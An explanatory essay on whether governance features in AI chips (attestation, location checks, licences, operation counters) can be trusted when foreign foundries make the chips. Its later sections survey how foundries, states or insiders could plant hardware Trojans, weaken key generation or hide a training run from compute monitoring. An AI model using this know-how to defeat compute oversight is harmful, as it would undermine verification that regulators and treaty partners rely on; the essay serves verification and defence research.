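# Can AI chips made in foreign foundries carry governance features that others can trust?

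## How an AI chip is made and what a governance feature in it does

AI accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. A well-known example, Nvidia's H100, has 80 billion transistors, and the largest developers train their systems on 100,000 or more chips of that class. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computing researcher at the University of Chester, gives three reasons why governments now see these chips as a means of regulating AI. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold the chips, and the number of operations the chips perform gives a rough measure of what a developer is doing with them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

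A governance feature is a function in an AI chip, or attached to it, that lets someone other than the owner verify or limit how the owner uses the chip. The party that relies on the feature, such as an export control agency, a treaty inspectorate or a rival state, is called the verifier. Much of the debate about these features concerns how the owner could defeat them, but the manufacturer could in principle also build a weakened version into every chip it delivers. The manufacturer is usually a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, often in another country. Whether a verifier has grounds to trust the feature depends on who handles the chip before it reaches a data center and what each of them can see or change.

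### From design to data center

Levine (2020), in *The Die is Cast*, counts hundreds of steps between a chip's specification and its distribution. For an Nvidia accelerator, they begin with engineers at the company, which is based in Santa Clara, California. The engineers describe the circuit's behavior in a hardware description language, much as programmers write code. Design software turns the description into a list of connected logic gates, drawn from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells, such as inverters. The engineers also add larger finished blocks licensed from outside vendors. The designer can read and change everything it wrote itself, but it knows less about the blocks it bought because, as Levine points out, a buyer has no trusted copy of such a block to compare it with.

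The software then places every cell and routes every wire. The result is the layout, a file of the geometric shapes in each layer of the chip. Nvidia sends this file to its foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which then has the chip's complete geometry. TSMC does not need the engineers' code or their notes on what each block is for, although a skilled team could work out much of that from the shapes.

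TSMC or a contractor converts the layout into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. Lithography machines project these patterns onto a silicon wafer. The finest layers use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines that use it. Between exposures, the foundry deposits material, etches it away, and implants ions that set the transistors' electrical properties. It builds the transistors first, then adds the metal wiring on top, in 20 or more layers on a complex chip. Only the foundry handles the chip during this stage, and the designer sees only the measurements the foundry shares. A change to one mask would affect every chip printed from it.

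Before the wafer is cut, test equipment touches each die (one chip's worth of silicon) with fine probes and runs electrical checks on it. The designer or a specialist contractor usually handles the testing. The checks look for manufacturing faults, and they are good at confirming that the chip works as designed. Levine notes that automatically generated test patterns can catch a change to a known function but will miss added circuitry, because the program that generates them has no information about which input would activate it.

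The good dies go on to packaging, where an accelerator gets its memory. TSMC also does most of this work, using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) that sets the logic die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that no other packager offers the process at comparable scale or yield, and that only three firms make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. A packager handles every die individually and controls the wiring between the die and the outside world, though it never needs the logic die's layout.

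At some point in manufacture the chip also receives an identity. On the H100, according to a study by the research organization RAND that Ansari cites, this consists of cryptographic keys fused into the silicon. They anchor the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and on which its other security checks depend. One of those checks is secure boot, in which the chip starts only with firmware, the low-level software that runs it, that carries a valid signature. Nvidia can replace firmware years after the sale, but a fused key is permanent. The company that operates the key-writing equipment may be able to copy the keys unless the procedure prevents it.

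Finished chips then go to assembly plants, which mount them on circuit boards and build the boards into servers, and from there to distributors and data-center operators. Many companies handle the chips in this last stage, and buyers of other kinds of chips have found that counterfeits can get in. Levine reports that in 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked online vendors of military-grade chips for quotes on part numbers that did not exist. Vendors in China made at least 40 offers, and a handful of them delivered parts.

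Nvidia, AMD and Google all follow roughly this route. None of them owns a plant for advanced logic, and all three rely on TSMC, whose leading factories are in Taiwan. Some of the work has begun to move to the US. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made at TSMC's Arizona plant, although the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging at that time. Huawei is the exception. US export controls have cut it off from TSMC since 2020, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes its Ascend accelerators in China. Assessments of how far behind this leaves Huawei vary widely. Ansari cites one that puts Chinese manufacturing "generations behind" in key segments and another in which Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

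Outside China, production of advanced chips is highly concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect little else. People who want governance features usually welcome the concentration of production, since a few governments and firms could put a feature into nearly every advanced AI chip in the world. But nearly all of those chips would come from the same company's factories, so a verifier who distrusts TSMC, or the government with the most influence over it, could not get a comparable chip elsewhere.

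### Attestation, location, licences and metering

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The verifier sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old response. The chip combines the number with a digital fingerprint of its firmware and settings, signs the result with a private key that stays inside the root of trust, and sends it back. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a reference value. Nvidia runs this check as a cloud service, using reference manifests for the comparison. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, according to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A valid signature proves that the signer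 held the key, but the verifier needs other evidence that the signer is the chip as designed.

Location verification tells the verifier roughly where a chip is. The most developed method measures delay. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with its key and replies, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light; one millisecond means at most 150 kilometers. Each landmark's measurement gives a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. Ansari reports an estimate that a working network would need several dozen landmark servers and cost under $1 million over several years. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology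 puts the precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait. The method also locates the key rather than the chip itself, so a second machine with a copy of the key could answer just as well.

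An operating licence allows a chip to run at full performance for a fixed period or amount of use. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a signed licence, a security module on the chip checks it, and the chip slows down or stops when the licence runs out. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its performance. Another proposal, from the researcher James Petrie, would spread the licence check over thousands of tiny blocks across the die. Licensing is attractive for export control because the issuer can refuse to renew a smuggled chip's licence. The main objection is political, because whoever issues licences could switch off another country's data centers. Ansari expects many states to refuse chips on those terms.

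Use metering counts the work a chip does. Several rules depend on such a total. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. But firmware can access these counters, because Nvidia's engineers built them for debugging and had no reason to protect them from the chip's owner. Petrie and colleagues propose moving the counting to a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that monitors the AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure. A verifier would still learn little from one chip's count, even if it were perfectly accurate. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10,000 chips need about 29 days to reach the EU figure, and each performs only a ten-thousandth of the total. The verifier therefore has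 to add up the counts from all the chips and know that none is missing.

### What ships and what exists on paper

Ansari grades twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and the rest are "speculative". Ansari based the grades on a survey of published work rather than on tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

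| Feature | In products | Proposed | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Signed reports on a chip's identity and firmware, for cloud security | Reports that hold up against a state with physical access to the chip | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D for governance use |
| Location verification | Software that estimates position from network delay | Checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Near-term in software; requires R&D in hardware |
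| Operating licences | Paid unlocking of features, which Intel has sold for some processors | Licences that a regulator can let lapse | Requires R&D; remote disablement politically speculative |
| Use metering | Performance counters open to firmware | Protected counts and hard caps | Requires R&D |

The attestation row is split because engineers had a particular kind of attacker in mind. Nvidia designed its security functions for clouds, where customers share machines and must not read each other's data. RAND's study, which Ansari quotes, warns that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In arms control, a verifier faces an owner who has physical access to the chip and a laboratory nearby. Scale is also a problem, because a large training run uses thousands of chips. Ansari, relying on an earlier report, describes the protected mode on AI chips as limited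 to one chip at a time, with wider support promised for a later generation.

Closing these gaps would take years. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden the hardware, and Ansari cites another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. On these estimates, if firms started at the end of 2026, the chips would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

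None of the ratings covers how anyone would know that a particular chip contains the feature as designed, but Ansari raises the question when discussing attackers. Even a state could not economically open and edit thousands of chips one at a time, so Ansari sees a more serious danger in a change during design, packaging or fabrication that affects an entire production run.

### Demand from Washington

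Location verification, prompted by smuggling, is the feature closest to general use. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of a customer's chips. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, and Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites in person. The company gave no start date for the requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a program that customers install themselves and that relies on chip telemetry and network delay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that it includes cryptographic attestation on the two newest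 generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, the H100's generation. The software cannot switch a chip off, according to TechSpot, so it does not function as an operating licence.

Congress may soon require a governance feature of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*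 reports, citing unnamed people, that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for the annual defense package by early December, though the package still had to pass.

The Chip Security Act would allow many kinds of mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee approved in March, under which a "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits on a predictable schedule give a smuggler time to move things around. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. Under that wording, the department could accept audits and software, which would not require any chip designer to change a layout.

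## What it would take for such a feature to be credible

An audit at a customer's site might satisfy the Commerce Department that an exported chip is where it should be, but it probably would not satisfy a rival government checking American data centers under a treaty. Both judgments could be right, because the people trying to deceive the department would be different from those trying to deceive the rival government.

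A governance feature is credible to a verifier, against a given adversary, when the verifier has evidence that the feature works as described and the adversary could not have faked that evidence. The evidence must cover enough chips that the adversary would gain little by cheating with the rest. It can come from the verifier's own inspection or from someone the verifier has separate reasons to believe.

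Whether a feature is credible depends heavily on the adversary, since a design that works against a private group could fail against a state. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which describes James Petrie's design for licence checks spread across the die, mainly considers a well-funded private group, such as a secret $1 billion project. It treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case.

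### Credibility, security and reliability

Electrical tests on a finished die are good evidence that a feature is reliable, meaning that it works when nobody interferes with it, but they are poor evidence that a dishonest manufacturer hasn't tampered with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

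A feature is secure if it resists attack, even if outsiders can't tell that it does. Suppose TSMC made a batch of chips exactly to an excellent design, but nobody outside TSMC and the company that designed the chips could see the design or the factory. The chips would be secure, but a foreign verifier would have no grounds for relying on them.

Much of the security now on sale depends on trusting the manufacturer. For example, a trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that shields code and data from the machine's operator. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), current versions assume that the manufacturer is honest. A bank renting cloud computers may accept that assumption, but treaty inspectors cannot.

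The chip's owner has to trust the feature too. In *flexHEG*, a talk on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (designs that combine a guarantee processor with a protective enclosure), Davidad says the owner needs to know that nobody can use the hardware to secretly read or alter the owner's data, and that the governing authority can block computations only under policies it has disclosed. Davidad also says the authority needs to control which computations can run, even if foreign governments covertly help the owner.

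A hidden change to the chip could break any of these assurances. Petrie and Aarne also consider sabotage, in which a state plants a flaw that causes unpredictable errors and slows a rival's AI work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore requires that devices trusted by all parties be fully open source and auditable, and withstand tampering even by states.

### Three standards of protection

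No practical attack can defeat a tamper-proof feature. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, made this the goal, calling for "no technically viable means to bypass the check".

A tamper-responsive feature detects an intrusion and reacts before the intruder can benefit, usually by erasing its keys or disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe a design in which a fine conducting mesh surrounds the hardware and a sensor monitors the mesh's electrical properties. Breaking the mesh changes the readings and triggers the response, and a battery keeps the sensor running if someone unplugs the machine. Some writers also call this tamper-proof. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses that label for a chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip when breached, but describes it as, in effect, a tamper-evident chip with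 built-in enforcement.

An attack may defeat a tamper-evident feature, but it leaves marks that an inspector can find later. CNAS considers tamper evidence a promising and relatively feasible next step for AI chips. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and inspectors could use the kinds of seals and cameras used in nuclear monitoring. Petrie and Aarne concede that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could do so across a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without detection.

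The standard a verifier needs depends on whether the adversary cares about being caught. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape notice, so the risk of leaving signs of tampering may be enough to deter it. That risk won't deter an overt adversary, such as a state that has decided to break a treaty openly. Petrie and Aarne conclude that tamper evidence is enough for verifying how chips are used, but that a guarantee about future use requires a tamper response.

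Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard against states. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits, so requiring absolute protection would probably rule out every available design. Petrie and Aarne similarly judge that states can likely compromise the best enclosures on the market. But each chip a state attacked would increase the risk that inspectors find physical traces or discrepancies in the chip registry.

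Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, inspects sites and takes environmental samples, so that a state diverting material has to expect to be caught. The IAEA cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely.

This is a good argument about covert cheating by a chip's owner, although the evidence may not arrive until the chips are already in use. Designers usually cannot fix a flaw in the circuit after the sale. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) calculate in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-center GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

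A seal or a mesh can only reveal tampering that happens after it is fitted, so it cannot show whether the foundry altered the circuit earlier. To detect that, the verifier has to compare the silicon with the design, which requires a trustworthy copy of the design and a way to examine the chip.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that any verifier can rely on a chip from a foundry it does not control. The argument has four premises:

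1. The feature gives assurance only if the silicon matches a design the verifier has examined.
2. Someone at the foundry can alter the silicon.
3. Some useful alterations would escape every check the verifier can afford.
4. Someone able to make them has a motive that outweighs the risk of exposure.

So the verifier cannot rely on the feature.

The conclusion holds if someone might have altered a chip and the verifier could not tell, even if no one has.

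Premise 1 is plausible because a chip with an altered counter could sign a false total with a genuine key. The verifier also has to examine the design, since a faithful copy of a design with a backdoor contains the backdoor. The main objection is that something other than the AI chip could do the checking. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. This would let the verifier treat the accelerator as a black box, but someone would still have to manufacture the interlock.

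Premise 2 is hard to dispute as a claim about what is physically possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adapts security controls from the US standards agency NIST, warns that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install backdoors that bypass all its other security mechanisms. The usual reply is that a verifier can choose a foundry whose staff and procedures it has reason to trust, as the US Department of Defense does when it accredits manufacturers.

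Engineering evidence can do more to settle premise 3 than the other premises. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the existing countermeasures and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. This finding is weaker than what the sceptic needs, because a combination of techniques might still catch every useful alteration, and the paper recommends several layers of defense. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. If the verifier can afford scans that reveal every change worth making, premise 3 is false.

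The main objection to premise 4 is that a foundry caught altering customers' chips could lose much of its business, so even a modest chance of discovery might deter it. The premise also requires someone to have both access and motive. A process engineer may have access but nothing to gain, and a foreign intelligence service with a motive may have no access unless it recruits such an engineer.

### One chip, two verifiers

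The premises can hold for one verifier but not for another, even when both rely on the same chip. For example, a future accelerator that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan could have a location check and a protected counter of operations.

The US export office wants to know whether chips sold to a cloud company in Malaysia have gone to China. Its likely adversary is a dishonest customer or a smuggling ring. Because Nvidia is an American company, the office can ask it for the design, the test results and a list of the chips' keys, and can penalize it for lying. TSMC has little obvious reason to help smugglers. The office might worry about a Chinese agent inside the factory, but otherwise it can reasonably accept Nvidia's certificates and TSMC's production records, backed by occasional visits to customers. Premise 4 therefore looks weak for this verifier, which may not need to take any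 chips apart.

Suppose that the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs, and China relies on the counters in American data centers. The adversary is then the US government, which has influence over Nvidia and might have some over TSMC. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of case, in which a government coordinates designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the verifier. Verifiers often trust one of these parties to check another, but that would achieve nothing here, because an Nvidia certificate would be close to a statement by the United States that it was complying.

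Petrie and Aarne also point out that a state subject to verification may help to design and make the governance hardware, and could introduce subtle weaknesses that others would struggle to rule out. China would therefore want evidence that its own people had helped to produce. Its engineers would need to study the design, its inspectors to choose chips from the racks, and its specialists to be present when a laboratory compared those chips with the design. The United States would face the same problem if it were verifying chips from Huawei and SMIC, because the designer and the foundry would both be Chinese.

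China's evidence might be of little use to the export office. A report from a Chinese laboratory would come from the government whose purchases the export rules restrict. It would also cover chips in American data centers, but the office wants to know about chips that may have left Malaysia.

### How many chips matter

A verifier can tolerate some altered chips if the adversary needs many. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing sensitive data might take only one compromised device, while escaping a licensing scheme might take thousands or millions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. Baker and colleagues likewise focus on activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

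For a limit on training, a simple formula gives the number. Suppose each altered chip performs *r* operations per second and leaves a fraction *u* of them out of its count. To hide *W* operations over *t* seconds, the cheater needs

*n* = *W* / (*r* × *u* × *t*)

altered chips. Take *W* as the EU's 10^25 operations and *r* as 4 × 10^14, as before. If the altered chips count nothing at all, the cheater needs about 1,600 of them for six months. If they leave out only a tenth of their work, which might be harder to notice, the six-month run takes about 16,000.

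Under a limit of this size, good evidence that no more than a few hundred American chips were altered would be enough for China to rule out a hidden run within six months. The export office can also tolerate some failures. If the location check failed on 1 percent of 100,000 exported chips, the office would lose track of 1,000, which is a problem for investigators but far below the 10,000 in Petrie's security goal. An AI company worried about theft can tolerate much less error, because a single altered chip in the wrong server might leak a valuable model.

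Having to alter thousands of chips is a serious obstacle for an owner, who must edit them one by one, but not for a foundry, which only has to change one mask. However, a verifier could expose the foundry's whole scheme by opening a single chip made with that mask, provided it could recognize the change.

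## What a foundry, a state or an insider could change

Whether a verifier recognizes a change to a chip depends on the kind of change, which depends partly on who made it. A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change that alters what a chip does. A foundry's managers could order one, a government could force them to, and an employee or intruder with access to the right files could insert one without telling anybody.

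### Three adversaries

A foundry's managers have the widest access, because they control the layout file, the masks and every machine on the production line. Levine points out that an attack during fabrication also requires detailed knowledge of the manufacturing stages, which the foundry has. But the foundry lacks the designer's code, so its engineers would have to find an accelerator's operation counter among tens of billions of transistors before they could weaken it. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, add that a customer would readily notice a larger chip, that moving existing circuits to make room could disrupt the chip's timing, and that a foundry usually has three months to deliver.

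The number of accomplices an attacker needs depends on the change. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who replaces one standard cell in the layout with another from the same library. The altered file goes through mask-making and production like any other, so nearly everyone in the factory could work on it without knowing it had been changed. Changing the manufacturing process would often take more people and cause departures from normal practice that others might notice. Either way, the managers would be risking the foundry's business.

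A state that directs the foundry gets the same access as its managers and can supply some of what they lack. If it also has influence over the designer, it can demand the code and the engineers' notes. It can promise everyone involved immunity in its own courts. But it still needs a few people at the foundry to cooperate and to keep quiet for as long as the chips are in use. It would probably care less than shareholders about the foundry's lost sales, unless the foundry mattered as much to its economy as TSMC does to Taiwan's. If exposed, the state might lose the treaty, because its rival would have grounds to stop complying too.

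Dorschel and colleagues judge that an attack needs only one person with access to the files, who could be an insider or a hacker who breaks into the foundry's storage or intercepts the layout on its way there. To find out how long a rogue employee would need, Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, altered the finished layout of a test chip so that its four encryption circuits leaked their keys. The whole attack took a little over an hour and worked on every manufactured sample they tested. Their chip used 65-nanometer technology, which is about two decades old, and was far simpler than an AI accelerator, where finding the right circuit would presumably take much longer. An insider also risks prison. A Taiwanese court recently sentenced one man to ten years just for stealing TSMC's secrets.

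Ordinary security measures can do a lot to stop an insider. Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticated file transfers, strict access controls and logs that record every change, so an employee who edited a layout would leave a record. The logs would be much less useful to a foreign verifier worried about the foundry's managers, or a state directing them, because those people could edit the logs too.

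### Why researchers limit the attacker

If a foundry can do anything it likes, no practical defense is feasible, according to Dorschel and colleagues. The designer can add circuits that detect tampering, but the foundry makes those circuits too and could alter them so that they never raise the alarm, as Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) point out in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*. If every copy of the chip comes from the same foundry, the designer may have no "golden chip", meaning one it knows to be unaltered, to compare with a suspect one. Electrical tests only show how a chip behaves under the conditions somebody thinks to try. Taking chips apart gives better evidence but destroys them, so nobody can examine the chips in use this way.

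This is a working assumption about what is practical, not a proof. A verifier with perfect images of every layer of every chip could in principle find any change to the silicon. Real foundries also have limits, including their budgets, delivery dates and the number of employees they can trust with a secret. Researchers therefore assume an attacker with particular limits and ask whether a given check would catch it.

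The results apply only within those limits. Dorschel and colleagues study swapped cells and leave out changes to the manufacturing process, while Trippel and colleagues study added circuitry. Both assume that the design was honest when the foundry received it. A method that caught every swapped cell in such a study could still miss a change to the process, and it would not test for a backdoor in the original design. A treaty inspectorate facing a state with influence over both the designer and the foundry would have to consider all of these attacks at once.

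### What an inspector could find

Swapped or added cells change the shapes on the chip, so images of the silicon should differ from the layout somewhere, though the difference may be very small. Dorschel and colleagues swapped three cells in one version of Ibex, a small open-source processor, and two in another. Either change made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, which could let software bypass secure boot. The researchers never manufactured the altered processors, but they had electron microscope images of nearly all the same cells from other chips, and the swaps would not have shown up in images of that quality. A simpler check might have caught either change, because a program that attempted a forbidden operation would have succeeded.

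Added cells take up space, need wiring and use power. Side-channel analysis looks for their effects by measuring a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. According to Dubrova and colleagues, it can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 the size of the original design. If that ratio holds for a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors, a Trojan could contain nearly 8 million transistors and escape detection even at the lower threshold. Normal variation between chips makes small differences harder to detect.

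Chips that nobody has tampered with can also differ from the designer's file. Dubrova and colleagues note that customers usually let manufacturers add redundant circuitry to increase the share of working chips. An inspector who finds an unexpected structure therefore needs a way to tell a legitimate addition from a Trojan, and the foundry's explanation may not be enough.

A chip's doping, the added impurities that determine how its transistors conduct, can change without any change to its wiring. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), an extended version of work from 2013, that altered doping could weaken a random number generator without making it fail its built-in self-test, standard randomness tests or an inspection of its wiring. Dubrova and colleagues write that the change cut the generator's strength from 128 bits to 32. An attacker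 who knew about the change would have to try only about 4 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can do. If a root of trust used such a generator to make its keys, the attacker might be able to guess them.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues soon showed, in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), that such changes could be seen. They removed the layers of a specially made chip down to the electrical contacts and used a scanning electron microscope to distinguish all four combinations of doping they were looking for. However, the contact layer needed up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer, and Dubrova and colleagues still considered the search extremely difficult in practice for a large, advanced chip.

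Dubrova and colleagues proposed improving the self-test instead. An attacker who knows the test patterns in advance can choose a change that passes them, so after the chips leave the foundry, the customer should load a secret value that determines the patterns. Trippel and colleagues are more optimistic about testing in general and say that doping changes of this kind are simple enough for tests after manufacture to detect. This need not conflict with the 2013 result, because the attacker in that case could prepare for a known test. That advantage is a reason to let whoever verifies a governance feature choose some of the tests, late enough that an attacker can't prepare for them.

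Changes to the manufacturing process can also make a chip unreliable. Thinner wires or weaker transistors may cause errors under heavy load or make the chip fail early. This would do little to help a data center operator hide a training run, but it would suit a saboteur, because the damage could look like an ordinary defect.

Small analog additions are hard to detect for a different reason. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) added a malicious analog circuit the size of a single gate to a processor. It escaped electrical testing because it stayed dormant, and side-channel analysis because it was so small. Their slides describe the trade-off that earlier attackers faced. A Trojan that hid from tests needed extra logic, which made it large enough for visual inspection or side-channel analysis to catch, while a small one was always active, so an analysis of the chip's behavior would catch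 it.

The added gate is still missing from the layout, so a complete set of sufficiently sharp images of the chip should reveal it. Trippel and colleagues, who include one of the A2 researchers, studied prevention by measuring how much room a finished layout leaves for such additions. In more than 60 layouts of three designs, they found that the existing ways of limiting that room were all incomplete and some were ineffective.

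Weakened test or configuration settings may leave no trace in the circuit's shape. Most modern chips store settings in fuses or memory, and the factory or a contractor enters some of them after the circuit is complete. Somebody might, for example, leave open a debugging port that the designer meant to close. Levine also includes dishonest testing, in which the tester passes a chip that contains a Trojan. Comparing the chip with its layout would not reveal the open port, so the verifier would have to read the settings and repeat the tests on equipment it trusts. The comparison would also not reveal the theft of a chip's keys during manufacture, because the chip would be exactly as designed.

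### Every chip or a few wafers

An insider who edits the layout will probably alter every chip, because the foundry will make its production masks from the altered file. To alter only some of the chips, someone has to order a second version of at least one mask, pay for it and decide which wafers it will print. One employee could hardly do this unnoticed, but the foundry's managers could arrange it. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a foundry that makes chips for bank cards and uses a separate mask to put a Trojan in a small subset of them. Taking a few cards apart would then not show that the batch was clean. Changing the manufacturing process for only some chips might be cheaper, since the foundry could perhaps treat a few wafers differently without making a new mask.

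The hidden six-month training run calculated earlier needs about 1,600 AI chips that count none of their work. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for roughly 60 dies the size of the H100's, so those chips could come from about 27 wafers if every die works. Only one chip in 2,500 would be altered out of 4 million, which is roughly Nvidia's data-center shipments for 2023.

The cheater would also have to bring those 1,600 chips together for a hidden training run. Somebody would have to track the altered dies through cutting, packaging and assembly, then send them to the right data center. This would involve more people, often at other companies, and create shipping records. In the bank-card example, the foundry doesn't need to know which cards contain the Trojan, because the attack can start by itself on any of them. Putting the altered chips in one place would also make them easier to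 find by inspecting data centers. In a facility with 10,000 chips, they would be about one in six.

### The record of real cases

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry inserting one since. Dubrova and colleagues mention claims that some PCs contained malicious circuits and that certain processors had backdoors in their random number generators, but say nobody had confirmed them. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that China had used a tiny chip on data-center motherboards to infiltrate American companies. Levine calls the reported events unverifiable. Even if they happened, the tampering would have taken place during assembly, not at a chip foundry.

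The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that foundries are honest. Levine says there is no assured way to determine whether someone has tampered with a chip, and few buyers have the equipment to look. According to Trippel and colleagues, the US government identified untrusted foundries in 2005 as the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain. The two decades since then without a public example are some reason to think such attacks are rare, although a government that found one might keep it secret.

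Theft by insiders, by contrast, is well documented. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. A court sentenced him to ten years in April 2026, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). It found that he had collected TSMC's secrets to help his new employer improve its bids, mainly to improve his own performance at work. The court also fined Tokyo Electron $4.8 million, though the company says neither the court nor its own investigation found that it had organized the theft.

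Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* describes how one TSMC employee opened a file about the company's 2-nanometer process on his laptop in a meeting room at headquarters and let Chen photograph the screen. Another employee borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password, searched the company's database and sent Chen pictures of sensitive files. So insiders at the world's leading foundry could reach some of its most valuable information by simple means, and at least one did so under a colleague's name.

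But these people only copied documents. The files described TSMC's own manufacturing processes, and the court's account does not mention any customer's layout or whether the borrowed password would have allowed its user to change a file. A saboteur would need to be able to edit a layout, with or without permission, and know the customer's chip well enough to make a useful change that the foundry's own checks would miss.

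Another case is closer to what a state adversary might do. In July 2026 prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, with copying 21 documents for use in China. AFP's *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China* reports that prosecutors accuse him and a partner of planning to set up a company there, recruit Taiwanese engineers and have them infiltrate Taiwan's chip industry. EFE's *La Fiscalía taiwanesa acusa a un exdirectivo de TSMC* adds that the case grew out of an investigation into a suspected Chinese spy network. If the charges are true, the two planned to place people inside Taiwanese chip companies, as a state would need to do to sabotage chips without management's help. Their alleged aim, though, was to bring technology to China.

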